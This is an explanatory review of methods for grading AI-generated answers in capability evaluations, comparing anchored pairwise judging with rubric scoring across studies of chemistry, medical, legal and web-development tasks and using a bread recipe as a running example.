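The candidate's average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.8. The anchor's is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8. The difference is −1.0, so the final score is 3.0. If the same candidate's average were 0.4 higher than that of a second, weaker anchor, it would score 4.4 against that anchor and 3.7 on average across the two.

A score of 3.0 means only that this judge put the candidate recipe one point below the anchor on a five-point scale. It doesn't mean that the recipe is three-quarters as good as the anchor, and it isn't the probability that the recipe will work. The subgoal scores are more informative, since they show that the whole difference came from the dough.

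The example also shows how severity cancels. If a harsher judge took a point off every score, the averages would be 1.8 and 2.8, and the final score would still be 3.0. Severity stops cancelling at the ends of the scale. If a lenient judge added two points to every score, the anchor's dough score would be 6, but the scale caps it at 5. The averages would be 4.5 and 5.0, and the final score would rise to 3.5. A very lenient judge therefore makes answers look more alike than they are.

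Anchored pairwise comparison is clearly better than a rubric at catching mistakes that nobody foresaw. The answer that told readers to stir yeast into boiling water scored 9 out of 10 on the simple bread rubric because no criterion mentioned the water. If the anchor recipe uses lukewarm water, a judge model comparing the two can see the difference without a criterion for it, although it still has to know which temperature is correct and mention the mistake.

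But good advice can still compensate for a fatal mistake. If a recipe matches the anchor in everything except that it bakes the loaf at 300°C for 40 minutes, the judge might lower its baking score from 3 to 1. Since baking has a weight of only 20%, the final score falls by 0.4, to 3.6, and the burnt loaf ends up close to parity. Even if the anchor had a 5 for baking and the candidate a 1, the loss would be only 0.8. The judge can punish critical mistakes more harshly than minor ones, as Kaunismaa and colleagues say, but only within a subgoal, because the weights limit how much any one subgoal can lower the final score.

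### Why the order is random

Kaunismaa and colleagues randomise the order in which the judge model sees the two answers. If the candidate always came first, a judge with a position bias would push every score in the same direction.

Suppose the judge gives the first recipe an extra 0.3 points. A candidate that deserves a 3.0 would get 3.3 when it comes first and 2.7 when it comes second. Random ordering turns this bias into noise, so the errors cancel out over many comparisons. A score from a single comparison is still off by 0.3, and with only a few comparisons the candidate may come first more often than second, which would inflate its average score.

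Random ordering does not correct for biases about the text itself. For example, a judge biased towards longer recipes will favour the longer one in either position.

### Whether the anchors have to be correct

Kaunismaa and colleagues say that anchor answers don't need to be correct, because they only have to provide a consistent reference for comparison. The judge is supposed to assess whether the candidate is better or worse than the anchor, not how closely it resembles it. For example, if the anchor is a bread recipe with a baking temperature of 300°C and the candidate's recipe uses 220°C, a competent judge should give the candidate the higher score. A test on harmless, published laboratory procedures gave their claim some support.

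The claim depends on the judge being able to tell when the anchor is wrong. If the judge can't reliably determine how hot an oven should be, it may well use the anchor's figure as evidence of the right temperature.

Errors that both answers share are a bigger problem. If both recipes stir the yeast into boiling water, the judge has no difference to discuss. Even if it marked both recipes down for the mistake, the subtraction would remove the penalty, just as it removes the judge's severity. The candidate would score about 4, even though neither recipe would produce bread. Using several anchors helps only if some of them get the step right. Language models often learn from similar material, so they may well make some of the same mistakes.

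The subgoals also come from the anchors. If none of the anchor recipes mentioned letting the dough rise, that step would not become a subgoal, and a candidate that explained it well might get little credit.

The ranking of candidates can therefore still be useful when the anchors contain errors, as long as the judge is knowledgeable and the errors aren't widely shared. Anchor quality still matters, though. Kaunismaa and colleagues aim for good anchors because with very poor ones every candidate would score close to 8, and the method could no longer distinguish between candidates.

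### What parity leaves out

The subtraction that removes the judge's severity also removes the overall level of the two answers. If the candidate and the anchor both get 2 on every subgoal, the candidate's final score is 4.0. It is also 4.0 if both get 5, even though two answers at that level would probably both work and two at the lower level would both fail.

The anchor's level also determines which scores are possible. Both averages must lie between 1 and 5, so if the anchor's average is a, the final score has to lie between 5 − a and 9 − a:

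| Anchor's average | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 3.8 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| 5.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

Against the anchor in the bread example, even a perfect recipe could score no more than 5.2. Against a perfect anchor, the maximum is parity. A score of 4.0 could therefore be the best possible result or the worst, depending on the anchor, and a model that seems to have stopped improving just above parity may have reached the highest score the anchor allows. Poor anchors are also slightly less worrying than they seem, because only an excellent candidate could score 8 against a useless anchor, and a useless candidate would still score 4.

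For the same reason, scores on different tasks aren't directly comparable. A 3.5 against excellent anchors may reflect a better answer than a 4.5 against mediocre ones, and an average over several tasks can combine scores measured against anchors of different quality.

Parity was probably a demanding standard in this study. The anchor answers were usually much longer than the candidate answers were allowed to be, which Kaunismaa and colleagues say made the anchors quite difficult to outscore. A candidate could therefore fall short of parity partly because it had less room for detail. The difference in length doesn't affect comparisons between candidates with the same length limit, but it is another reason not to treat a score of 4 as the point where an answer becomes useful.

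### Useful to an experienced chemist

The judge model's prompt must also specify who will use the instructions, because instructions that suit an expert may baffle a beginner. Kaunismaa and colleagues told the judge to assume an experienced chemist who has the necessary resources but has not done this particular task. They chose an expert because they were concerned that a judge told to assume a novice would give too much weight to simplicity and too little to correctness.

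This is a sensible choice for comparing the technical quality of two texts, but it limits what we can infer about uplift from the score. The instruction "knead to full gluten development, then prove until nearly doubled" is correct and sufficient for a baker, but a novice may not know what the dough should look like at either point. A judge thinking of the baker would score it highly, and might give little or no credit to a longer recipe that explained how to test the dough with a finger. A text can therefore score highly and still give very little uplift to novices, the group covered by OpenAI's April 2025 threshold for biology and chemistry.

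A high score also doesn't show uplift for experts, because the judge considers whether an expert could succeed with the answer but not whether the same expert would have succeeded without it.

Kaunismaa and colleagues chose the anchors for quality, not to represent what somebody could find without the model, so the anchors don't supply the missing baseline. They use "uplift" to mean that one model's answers got better with help from another model. An anchored score can measure this improvement without anybody trying to follow the instructions.

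## Evidence from expert graders

The obvious way to check a grading method is to have experts grade the same answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues did a small check of this kind on their judge model for hazardous tasks, and RAND ran a broader test of rubric graders. Neither compared anchored scores with rubric scores in the form evaluators would use, so the closest evidence comes from harmless topics, where two good studies have conflicting results.

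### Experts on 120 pairs of answers

Kaunismaa and colleagues recruited chemistry experts through Surge AI, a company that supplies human raters, to grade 120 pairs of answers, 30 for each of four tasks. The work took about a week and cost $20,545.50, or roughly $171 per pair, so the researchers left out their other four tasks.

The answers came from three models of differing ability. The researchers drew the answers at random, so 44 of the pairs contained two answers from the same model. This makes the test harder than one that always compares a strong model with a weak one.

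For each pair, the experts first chose the more useful answer and explained why. Their 8-point scale ran from one answer being much better to the other being much better, with no midpoint, so even an unsure expert had to favor one. They saw the judge model's written comparison of the two answers only afterwards, so it couldn't influence their choice.

Kaunismaa and colleagues then checked how well three methods matched the experts:

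| Method | Agreement rate | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model comparing the two answers | 88% | 0.54 |
| Keyword rubric | 75% | 0.32 |
| Always preferring the longer answer | 72% | 0.43 |

The rank correlation measures whether a method favoured an answer most strongly where the experts did. It is 1 if the two rankings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

If the agreement rates cover all 120 pairs, the judge model matched the experts on about 106 pairs, the keyword-counting rubric on 90, and the length rule, which picks the longer answer, on 86. The judge model's lead of 16 pairs over the rubric is probably too large to be luck, although four tasks are too few to show how much it would vary between tasks. On this evidence, the rubric was hardly better than the length rule, since its lead of four pairs could easily be luck and its rank correlation was lower.

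Cohen's kappa is lower than raw agreement, at 0.76 for the judge model, 0.50 for the rubric and 0.44 for the length rule if chance agreement is one half. The judge model's rank correlation is only moderate, at 0.54. The model usually picked the same winner as the experts but was worse at judging how much better the winner was, which is what an anchored score is supposed to measure.

The experts also rated the judge model's written comparisons. They rated 86 of the 120 (72%) above "okay" and five below it. One of those five was blank by mistake. The share above "okay" was about the same whether the two answers came from the same model or from different ones.

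These ratings are weaker evidence than the agreement rates, because a reader who doesn't check every claim can give a fluent argument a good mark. Surge AI's representative reported that the judge model caught most of the errors the experts had found. However, it sometimes got numbers wrong when correcting an answer, and it sometimes made overly charitable assumptions about the answer it had already judged better. Those assumptions could distort the subgoal scores. For example, a judge model that rates a recipe's dough highly may be too lenient about a doubtful oven temperature.

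### What the 88% supports

The study's most important limitation is that the judge model compared the two answers directly, whereas in an anchored comparison it is never given two candidate answers together.

Suppose one bread recipe lets the dough rise for an hour and another for ten minutes. A judge model that reads both is very unlikely to miss the difference. With anchors, the model compares each recipe with a cookbook's version in a separate grading. This gives it more chances to make a mistake, because it must detect the rising time in both gradings and treat it consistently. However, averaging over anchors and repeated gradings should remove some of the noise.

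Anchored scores could therefore match experts more or less often than 88% of the time. Testing this would require scoring both answers in each pair against the anchors and checking whether the experts preferred the one with the higher score. Kaunismaa and colleagues do not report this test, so the 88% supports pairwise judging but supports the anchored score only indirectly. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, also describes anchored comparisons with a reason for each criterion as untested.

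The 13-point gap between the judge model and the rubric is also hard to attribute to comparison alone. The judge model saw both answers at once instead of scoring each separately, but it also assessed whether technical details were right, while the rubric only checked whether certain terms appeared. An expert-written rubric like AISI's, applied by an equally capable judge model, might have scored well above 75%. *SoK* cites a study of US exams in which a pairwise judge that also had a rubric did only as well as ordinary rubric grading.

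The experts were asked to choose the answer that would be more useful to a novice, while the judge model's instructions described an experienced chemist. The experts and the judge model may have agreed so often because the errors in these answers would have caused novices and chemists alike to fail. Or the experts may have found it hard to think like novices and judged technical quality instead, in which case we learn little about novices from the study. Either way, the experts only ranked pairs of texts, so their choices don't measure uplift.

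The 88% figure comes from a version of the judge model's instructions that the researchers revised after the trial. They cut the number of points the model had to discuss under each subgoal from ten to four and added a reminder about unit conversions, where the experts had noticed errors. Testing a revision on the same answers that prompted it can inflate the score, but this matters little here because the original version scored 87%.

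Kaunismaa and colleagues also give no agreement rate between experts, which makes the judge model's 88% hard to interpret. If two experts would agree on only 90% of such pairs, 88% is about as good as a judge can get, but if they would agree on 99%, the judge model has a good deal of room to improve.

### RAND's test of five rubric methods

The keyword rubric is a weak representative of rubric scoring. RAND's study is a better guide to what a judge model can do with a rubric that people wrote, because it measured how far the judge's scores fell from experts' scores on the same answers. Dev and colleagues compared five ways of using a rubric:

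- **Single rubric.** The judge model gets the whole rubric in one prompt and returns a score.
- **Metaprompting.** A language model first rewrites the rubric to make it clearer and more structured.
- **List of items.** The judge model marks each item separately as met or not met, and the marks are added up.
- **Criteria decomposition.** A language model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and software tunes their weights.
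- **Prompt optimisation.** Software searches for the wording of the prompt that gives the smallest errors on artificial examples.

They tried these methods on four sets of material that experts had already graded: 235 school essays, several hundred chatbot responses to harmful requests, 48 answers to specialist biology questions, and 70 logs of AI agents attempting a biology task. Five models served as judges, four from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, all now well behind the frontier.

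The measure was the average distance between the judge model's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale. An error of 12% on a 20-point bread rubric would mean that the judge was off by 2.4 points on average. For GPT-4.1, which did best overall, the errors were as follows:

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | Agent logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
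| Metaprompting | 13.1% | 43.6% | 12.9% | 13.3% |
| List of items | – | – | 14.4% | 8.6% |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6% | 23.5% | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 20.2% | 46.9% | 12.2% | 18.8% |

The single rubric, the simplest method, had the lowest error in 14 of the 20 combinations of five models and four sets of material, and tied for lowest in another. Many of the differences were small, but some of the more elaborate methods failed badly on the harmful requests. Dev and colleagues suspect that rewriting a rubric can add noise, and that the methods trained on artificial examples learned quirks that real answers didn't share.

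Smaller models were the main exception. On the biology answers, grading one item at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26% to 16% and also helped the two small OpenAI models, but it made the two larger models slightly worse. A small model may lose track of a long list of criteria that a larger one can handle at once. If so, the accuracy benefit of splitting up rubrics should shrink as judge models improve.

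Dev and colleagues' headline result is that the single rubric reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to baseline graders. But the baseline graders were weaker models using the same rubric, so that reduction shows the value of a better judge model. The evidence for the method itself is in comparisons like the table above, where the model stays the same.

In a small pilot, they also had three non-experts grade the essays and three grade the biology answers. GPT-4.1 came closer to the experts than the non-experts did on both, although the difference on the biology answers was not statistically significant in the most cautious analysis.

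These results are encouraging for rubric scoring, but they may not hold for the answers that matter most. All 48 biology answers came from Mistral-7B, a small, old model, whereas the problems AISI had with rubrics tended to appear with newer models. Dev and colleagues also think some of their material may be close to the point where it can't show further improvement, because the remaining errors reflect ambiguous questions or mistakes by the expert graders.

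RAND's errors can't be compared with the 88% either, because the size of a judge's scoring errors doesn't determine how well it ranks pairs. A judge model that gives every recipe two points too many out of 20 has an error of 10% but ranks every pair correctly. Another judge might have a smaller error but put many close pairs in the wrong order. RAND also did not test pairwise judging.

### Comparing both approaches on the same material

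Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison on harmless material in *WebDevJudge*. They used 654 pairs of web pages, each pair built by two models in response to the same request. Two annotators with software engineering backgrounds had chosen the better page in each pair or declared a tie. Li and colleagues then had 17 models grade the pages in two ways. In single-answer grading, the judge model scored each page separately from 1 to 5 on 13 criteria, and the page with the higher total won. In pairwise judging, it scored both pages side by side on the same criteria, much as the judge in an anchored comparison marks two answers together.

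For all 17 models, pairwise judgments matched the annotators' more often than separate grades did, by 5 to 16 percentage points. The highest agreement was 70%, from GPT-4.1 judging in pairs, compared with 61% when it graded pages separately. People who compared the same pages reached about 85%.

The type of criteria made a large difference. Li and colleagues also gave eight of the models a detailed rubric for each request, made up of simple tests that a page either passed or failed. Excluding ties, pairwise judging beat single-answer grading by an average of about 15 points when these models used the 1-to-5 scales, but by only about 5 points when they used the rubrics. For GPT-4.1, the advantage fell from 14 points to 7.

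That result may slightly overstate how well rubrics work, because the annotators had consulted the same rubrics when they chose the better page. Still, it suggests that much of the weakness of single-answer grading comes from asking a model for a vague mark out of five, rather than having it answer the easier questions in a rubric.

Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*. They asked models to measure three qualities of short political texts: fear of immigration in survey answers, negativity in campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in congressional hearings. People had already compared many pairs of these texts, and a Bradley–Terry model had turned their choices into a score for each text. The researchers tested which method came closest to those human scores.

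When the models simply wrote down a number from 1 to 9, the numbers bunched up. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Pairwise comparisons did better than these raw scores. But a language model doesn't only produce one number. It assigns a probability to every number it might have written, and Licht and colleagues used those probabilities to calculate an average:

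score = Σ s · P(s) / Σ P(s)

The weighted score is the sum of s × P(s), where s is each number on the scale and P(s) is the judge model's probability of writing it. Suppose the model's most likely score for each of two bread recipes is 7, with a probability of 60%. For the first recipe, it puts 30% on 8 and 10% on 6. For the second, it puts 10% on 8 and 30% on 6. The written scores tie at 7, but the weighted scores are 7.2 and 6.8, so the first recipe wins.

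With this correction and five worked examples in the prompt, direct scoring ranked the texts at least as well as pairwise comparison did. For the largest Qwen model tested, the rank correlations with human scores on the three sets of texts were 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66 with direct scoring, and 0.84, 0.87 and 0.56 with pairwise comparison.

But the same model's direct scores were further from the human scores than its pairwise scores on two of the three sets, even though the direct scores ordered the texts better. The two methods were practically tied at predicting which of two texts people would choose. An evaluator who only wants to rank models could therefore use either method, but one who wants to know how far a model has advanced also needs accurate distances between scores, and pairwise comparison was still useful for those.

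Licht and colleagues also give a reason not to treat human labels as the truth. They picked 60 pairs of survey answers on which the model's direct scores and the human scores disagreed strongly. Four people then judged the pairs without knowing which method had favoured which text. The majority agreed with the model's scores on 41 pairs and with the original human scores on one. The original labels came from trained online workers, and chemistry experts may well be more careful. Even so, the experts could be wrong on some of the 12% of pairs where they and the judge model disagreed.

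### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is how the researchers read the scores. Li and colleagues used the numbers the judge models wrote, while Licht and colleagues used the probabilities behind them. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured the effect of this choice in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and probability-weighted averages picked the answer people preferred in 72% of those ties. When GPT-4o judged without first writing an explanation, pairwise ranking beat single-answer grading by about 6 points with the most likely scores, but by only 2.5 points with weighted averages.

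This can't explain everything. Each web page's total came from 13 separate marks, so ties and bunching should have been less of a problem than with a single mark out of nine.

The material probably matters more. Most of the political texts were short, and the models had to judge one quality in each. A web page is a long piece of code that can be good in some ways and bad in others. Li and colleagues argue that models lack the stable internal standard needed to grade a page by itself, while a comparison lets the judge concentrate on what differs. As evidence, they found that different judge models agreed with each other much more often when comparing pages than when grading them separately.

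The worked examples in the prompt may also have given Licht and colleagues' models some of the standard they would otherwise have lacked. A reference answer can also provide a standard. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), showing the judge a reference answer raised the accuracy of single-answer grading from 68% to 74% on average for 11 open models, and from 80% to 82% for two stronger OpenAI models. This partly supports using anchors, although the gain was small for the stronger judges.

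The strength of the judge model is a less convincing explanation. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better with pairs, while smaller models often did better with single answers, perhaps because using two texts at once takes a more capable model. But in *WebDevJudge* even the small models did better with pairs.

Long plans for dangerous tasks are more like the web pages than the survey answers, because they have many parts and one bad part can ruin the whole. Probability weighting is also harder to apply to them. Judge models usually reason at length before grading such plans, and Wang and colleagues found that reasoning first concentrates a model's probability on one score, which leaves less to average. Some companies also don't release the full probabilities. Running the judge several times and averaging the scores, as Kaunismaa and colleagues do, probably recovers part of the benefit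 but takes more compute.

So pairwise judging probably has an advantage on these tasks, as it did with the lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues. But the fair comparison is with a detailed rubric rather than a vague scale or a list of keywords, and the advantage over a detailed rubric in *WebDevJudge* was about 5 points.

The advantage also depends on a real difference between the answers. A judge that looks for differences may give weight to irrelevant ones. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that adding a distracting feature to an answer changed pairwise preferences far more often than preferences based on separate scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judge models forced to choose between answers they scored almost equally often picked different winners in repeated runs. Anchored comparison is less exposed to this second problem because the judge can give nearly equal answers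 nearly equal marks instead of having to pick a winner.

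## Evidence from answers of known quality

Experts can disagree or be wrong, so researchers also test grading methods on answers whose quality they already know. They can put the wrong oven temperature in a good bread recipe and check whether the score falls. They can also use a recipe that somebody has tried in a kitchen, or tell a model to write better and worse versions of one. Yang and colleagues, who had a model write better and worse versions of legal work, point out that rubric scoring and pairwise comparison define quality differently, so neither can be the standard for judging the other. Fixing the difference in quality beforehand avoids this problem, provided the difference is real.

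### Planting errors in good answers

Kaunismaa and colleagues took good answers to their hazardous tasks and had GPT-4.1 rewrite them with technical mistakes, some more obvious than others. GPT-4.1 played no other part in their grading. In a bread recipe, an obvious mistake would be setting the oven to 600°C, and a subtle one would be setting it slightly too hot. The researchers avoided the subtlest levels, where the changes were often arguably not mistakes.

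The judge model then compared each damaged answer with a separate, undamaged one. Another language model read the judge's written analysis and checked whether each planted mistake had counted against the answer.

| Method | Planted mistakes that lowered the score |
|---|---|
| Comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 50.9% |
| Comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge (next best) | 34.3% |
| Keyword rubric | 10.5% |

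A keyword rubric that lists "knead", "doubled in size" and "golden crust" takes no points off for an oven at 600°C.

The comparison caught almost five times as many mistakes but still missed about half. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 72.6% of even the most obvious ones. Missed mistakes can raise or lower a candidate's score, because the judge can also miss mistakes in the anchor answer, which makes the candidate look worse by comparison. Weak models make more mistakes, so missed mistakes probably help them most and make the gap between weak and strong models look smaller than it is.

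The result also depends heavily on the judge model. The four that Kaunismaa and colleagues tried are now old, and a current model might do considerably better.

The 50.9% could be too low, because Kaunismaa and colleagues don't report that experts checked whether the planted mistakes were real. It could also be too high, for two reasons. First, they excluded any mistake that the judge found in both answers, whereas in real use a shared mistake isn't penalized. Second, GPT-4.1 could only plant mistakes that it could recognize as mistakes. When a model makes a mistake on its own, it has usually learned the fact incorrectly, and a judge model with similar training may have learned the same error.

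### Catching errors or objecting to everything

A judge that criticises every oven temperature will catch all the wrong ones, so a planted-error test also needs to measure how often the judge objects to the same answer without the error.

*trajectory-judge* (2026) shows that the first figure can be misleading on its own. It tested judge models on records of AI agents handling refunds and similar requests. In 200 of the faulty records, one judge never saw the part containing the fault, so it could not have detected the fault. That judge still flagged between 34% and 76% of these records, depending on the type of fault, and it flagged the faultless versions just as often.

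Kaunismaa and colleagues had some protection against this because they counted a mistake as caught only if the judge's analysis addressed that particular detail. But they don't report how often the judge criticised the same details in answers that got them right.

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, made over 4,000 edited versions of generated images and of answers to questions about images. Human reviewers sorted the edits into real errors and harmless changes. Judge models then either scored an answer alone or chose between the edited version and the original.

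On the written answers, comparison looked much better than separate scoring. Across four judge models and four prompt styles, the judges failed to pick the original in an average of about 15% of pairs with a real error. When they scored answers separately, the score stayed the same after about 35% of real errors.

The results for harmless edits weaken this evidence. The judges picked the original in about 84% of those pairs, almost exactly as often as when the edit had introduced an error. Separate scores also changed after about 60% of the harmless edits, compared with 65% of the edits that introduced errors. Khan and colleagues suggest that a judge forced to choose will prefer one answer even when both are equally good, but that alone should split the choices about evenly. The judges may have reacted to traces of the editing, or the reviewers may have passed some edits that did real damage.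 A good part of the apparent success at catching errors may have been a preference for unedited text.

This test was also easier than anchored comparison, because the two answers in each pair were identical except for the edit. A judge comparing two separately written bread recipes has dozens of differences to consider, and the wrong oven temperature is only one of them. Scoring an answer next to a reference answer is more like anchored comparison. Khan and colleagues report that an earlier study of text-only tasks, *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), found this method the best at catching errors. In their own tests, it generally did worse than the best forms of pairwise comparison.

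### Rubrics written by doctors

A keyword list is easy to outperform. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answers to medical questions and graded the answers with rubrics from three established benchmarks, including HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by doctors.

Each damaged answer differed from the original by a single error of one of 13 types, such as a wrong dose or a wrong diagnosis. Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and physiotherapists, examined 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80% of these reviews, the reviewer judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment.

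On all three benchmarks, the original and damaged answers most often got the same score. Farrow and colleagues counted 1 when the original scored higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 when the damaged answer scored higher, so random guessing would average 0.5. The average was highest on HealthBench, at 0.599. It was close to 0.5 on HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of eleven.

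The clinicians all agreed that wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds could change a patient's care, yet these were among the errors the rubrics caught least well. This suggests that rubrics may be unreliable for grading answers that give instructions of any kind, since a wrong quantity or temperature can easily ruin the result.

The rubrics worked better when a criterion stated the specific fact changed by the error. In a separate experiment on medical questions with known answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific facts. On the hardest errors, the average fell from 0.79 to 0.66, and the share of ties rose from under 4% to 39%.

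They also tried adding a criterion for each type of error. This caught 91% of the invented evidence and 62% of the wrong treatments, but the grader often flagged real studies as invented, particularly recent ones. Checking an answer's claims against a web search caught most of the errors that the rubrics had missed, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been correct.

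So part of the rubric's failure in the test by Kaunismaa and colleagues comes from keyword counting, but expert-written rubrics also miss many errors. Farrow and colleagues used different errors and answers and did not test pairwise comparison, so we can't compare a HealthBench rubric's results with the 50.9%.

### Published procedures as candidate answers

A grading method should also give good answers high scores. For their second test, Kaunismaa and colleagues used a chemistry journal that contains roughly 2,000 detailed procedures for harmless compounds. Experts vet each procedure before publication. For each article, a language model wrote a question to which the article would be the ideal answer. Models then answered the questions, and the researchers built rubrics, subgoals and anchor answers from model answers as usual. They then graded the articles as if another model had written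 them.

| Candidate answer | Rubric | Anchored comparison (0 to 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Published procedure | 40.4% | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.1% | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.6% | 0.8 |

The vetted procedures scored level with the weakest model on the rubric, at about half of Claude's score, but ranked first in the anchored comparison. They also beat DeepSeek-R1, another model, which scored 3.9 on the same questions.

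This is probably the best evidence for anchored comparison because it tests the anchored score itself, unlike the 88% agreement with chemistry experts. It also supports the claim that anchors don't have to be correct. Kaunismaa and colleagues concluded that the model answers behind the rubrics were inaccurate, and the anchors may have been inaccurate too.

The size of the lead is harder to interpret. An expert-vetted procedure scored only 0.6 above parity against anchors that may have contained errors. If the judge gave the anchors 4.4 out of 5 on average, 4.6 was the highest score any answer could get. If it gave them a lower average, it still rated them nearly as high as the real procedure. In either case, it seems to have overrated the anchors. The journal is also public, so the judge model may have been trained on these procedures, which would make them easier to recognise as correct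 than a new answer.

Kaunismaa and colleagues warn that the test "likely exaggerates how bad rubrics are". The journal's procedures are complex and research-level, and models are probably much worse at them than at the tasks they use to measure uplift. The same process should produce a better rubric for a task models understand well.

### When a correct answer takes another route

A rubric built from model answers can fail a correct answer even if all of those model answers are right. Suppose a rubric is based on five bread recipes that all call for kneading the dough for ten minutes, letting it rise for an hour in a warm place and baking it in a tin. A no-knead recipe calls for a wet dough, left overnight and baked in a lidded pot. It makes very good bread but misses the points for kneading, the short rise and the tin. A recipe with the usual steps but the wrong amount of yeast could easily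 score higher.

This rubric measures how much an answer resembles its sources. That may be part of why Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82%, since models tend to write similar answers. For the chemistry test, Kaunismaa and colleagues blame inaccurate source answers. Different routes may not have been the main problem there, because the questions outlined some of the high-level steps, which should have kept the models fairly close to the article's method.

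Taking the criteria from an expert's answer doesn't solve the problem. *Rubricon* (2026), which describes a system for generating rubrics, reports a test in which candidate answers were compared with an expert's correct answer and each flaw became a new criterion. The new criteria tended to treat the expert's particular choices as requirements. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists this as a defect to check for. For example, if a prompt asks for code that reads a data file, the rubric shouldn't require one software library when another would do.

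*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) proposes testing whether a criterion is needed by editing a good answer to meet it and dropping the criterion if the answer gets no better. In its example, the question is which of several numbers is prime, and a proposed criterion requires two separate steps of reasoning. One answer justifies the right choice in a single step, and editing it to use two doesn't improve it, so the criterion is dropped. "Kneads the dough" would fail the same test, because adding kneading to the overnight recipe wouldn't improve the bread. The test requires a judge that can tell whether an edit helped, and someone must first think of the alternative recipe.

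For law exams, *SoK* recommends giving each alternative solution its own path through the rubric, so that graders judge later steps in light of the candidate's earlier choice. Under the same approach, a grader would assess the overnight recipe by the rules for overnight doughs.

*RubricBench* (2026) kept the judge model the same and changed only the rubric. Accuracy was about 85% with human-written rubrics, about 27 percentage points higher than with model-written ones. The chemistry test is therefore strong evidence against rubrics that models derive from their own answers, but much weaker evidence against rubrics in general.

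Anchored comparison has a milder form of the same weakness, because its subgoals come from the anchors and a judge may treat the anchor's method as the right one. Khan and colleagues found that rewording the reference answer raised the share of errors one judge model missed in written answers from 15.1% to 18.8%. They take this as a sign that such judges respond to surface similarity, and note that judges can penalise valid alternatives for departing from a reference.

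### Lawyers and three levels of quality

The study by Yang and colleagues is the largest of these tests in which experts used both methods on the same tasks. Its 30 tasks are the kind that large US law firms handle, such as summarising a contract or outlining a reply to a motion. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels, with instructions to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in depth, precision and four other respects. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments. Legal experts provided the rubrics, which included deductions for faults such as invented facts.

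For each task, the researchers combined all the lawyers' judgments into one ranking of the three levels. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison and 4.7 minutes per rubric score.

The two methods differed much less on individual judgments. A lawyer comparing two answers picked the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. With rubrics, the higher-level answer scored better 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Combining many judgments turned the modest advantage into a large one. Each pair of levels had about 17 comparisons per task, and if each comparison is independent and right two times in three, the majority will be right about nine times in ten. Averaging more rubric scores doesn't help in the same way if the rubric doesn't measure the difference between the levels.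 Answers from two different levels got the same points on a given criterion about three-quarters of the time.

All eight judge models in the study also did better with comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 89% with comparisons and 47% with rubric scoring. GPT-5.4's rubric scores did worse than chance, at 43%. GPT-5.4 gave the higher-level answers more points for meeting criteria but also took more points off for faults. Either it was too strict with these answers, or they did contain more faults and so weren't clearly better.

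The main difficulty with this test is that an answer counts as excellent because somebody told the model to make it excellent. An experienced lawyer found the differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred excellent answers to good ones 69 times out of 100, but nobody independently established the quality of each answer.

### The better answer was nearly always longer

The answer from the higher level was longer in 99.3% of the pairs. Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Always picking the longer answer would have recovered the intended order far better than the lawyers did.

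Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. Each pair kept its excellent answer but had a new lower-level answer that was longer than the excellent one. The share of these pairs in which the lawyers preferred the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

To estimate how much length mattered, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it:

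before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

L is the part of the preference associated with length, and Q is everything else. Solving the two equations gives an L of 13.3 percentage points and a Q of 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over a coin toss. The estimate is rough, and Q's share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

This weakens the case for comparison. With length balanced out, the model implies that lawyers would prefer the excellent answer 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. Those two figures come from different sets of pairs, and Yang and colleagues don't report rubric scores for the new answers, so we don't know whether comparison would still have done better than rubrics. The lawyers weren't necessarily biased towards long answers. A longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions and be more useful, and the newly written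 answers may have improved in substance as they got longer.

### What carries over from law

Like the answers in dangerous-capability evaluations, legal memos are long, have many parts, and take an expert to judge. Rubrics for either can miss things that an expert would notice.

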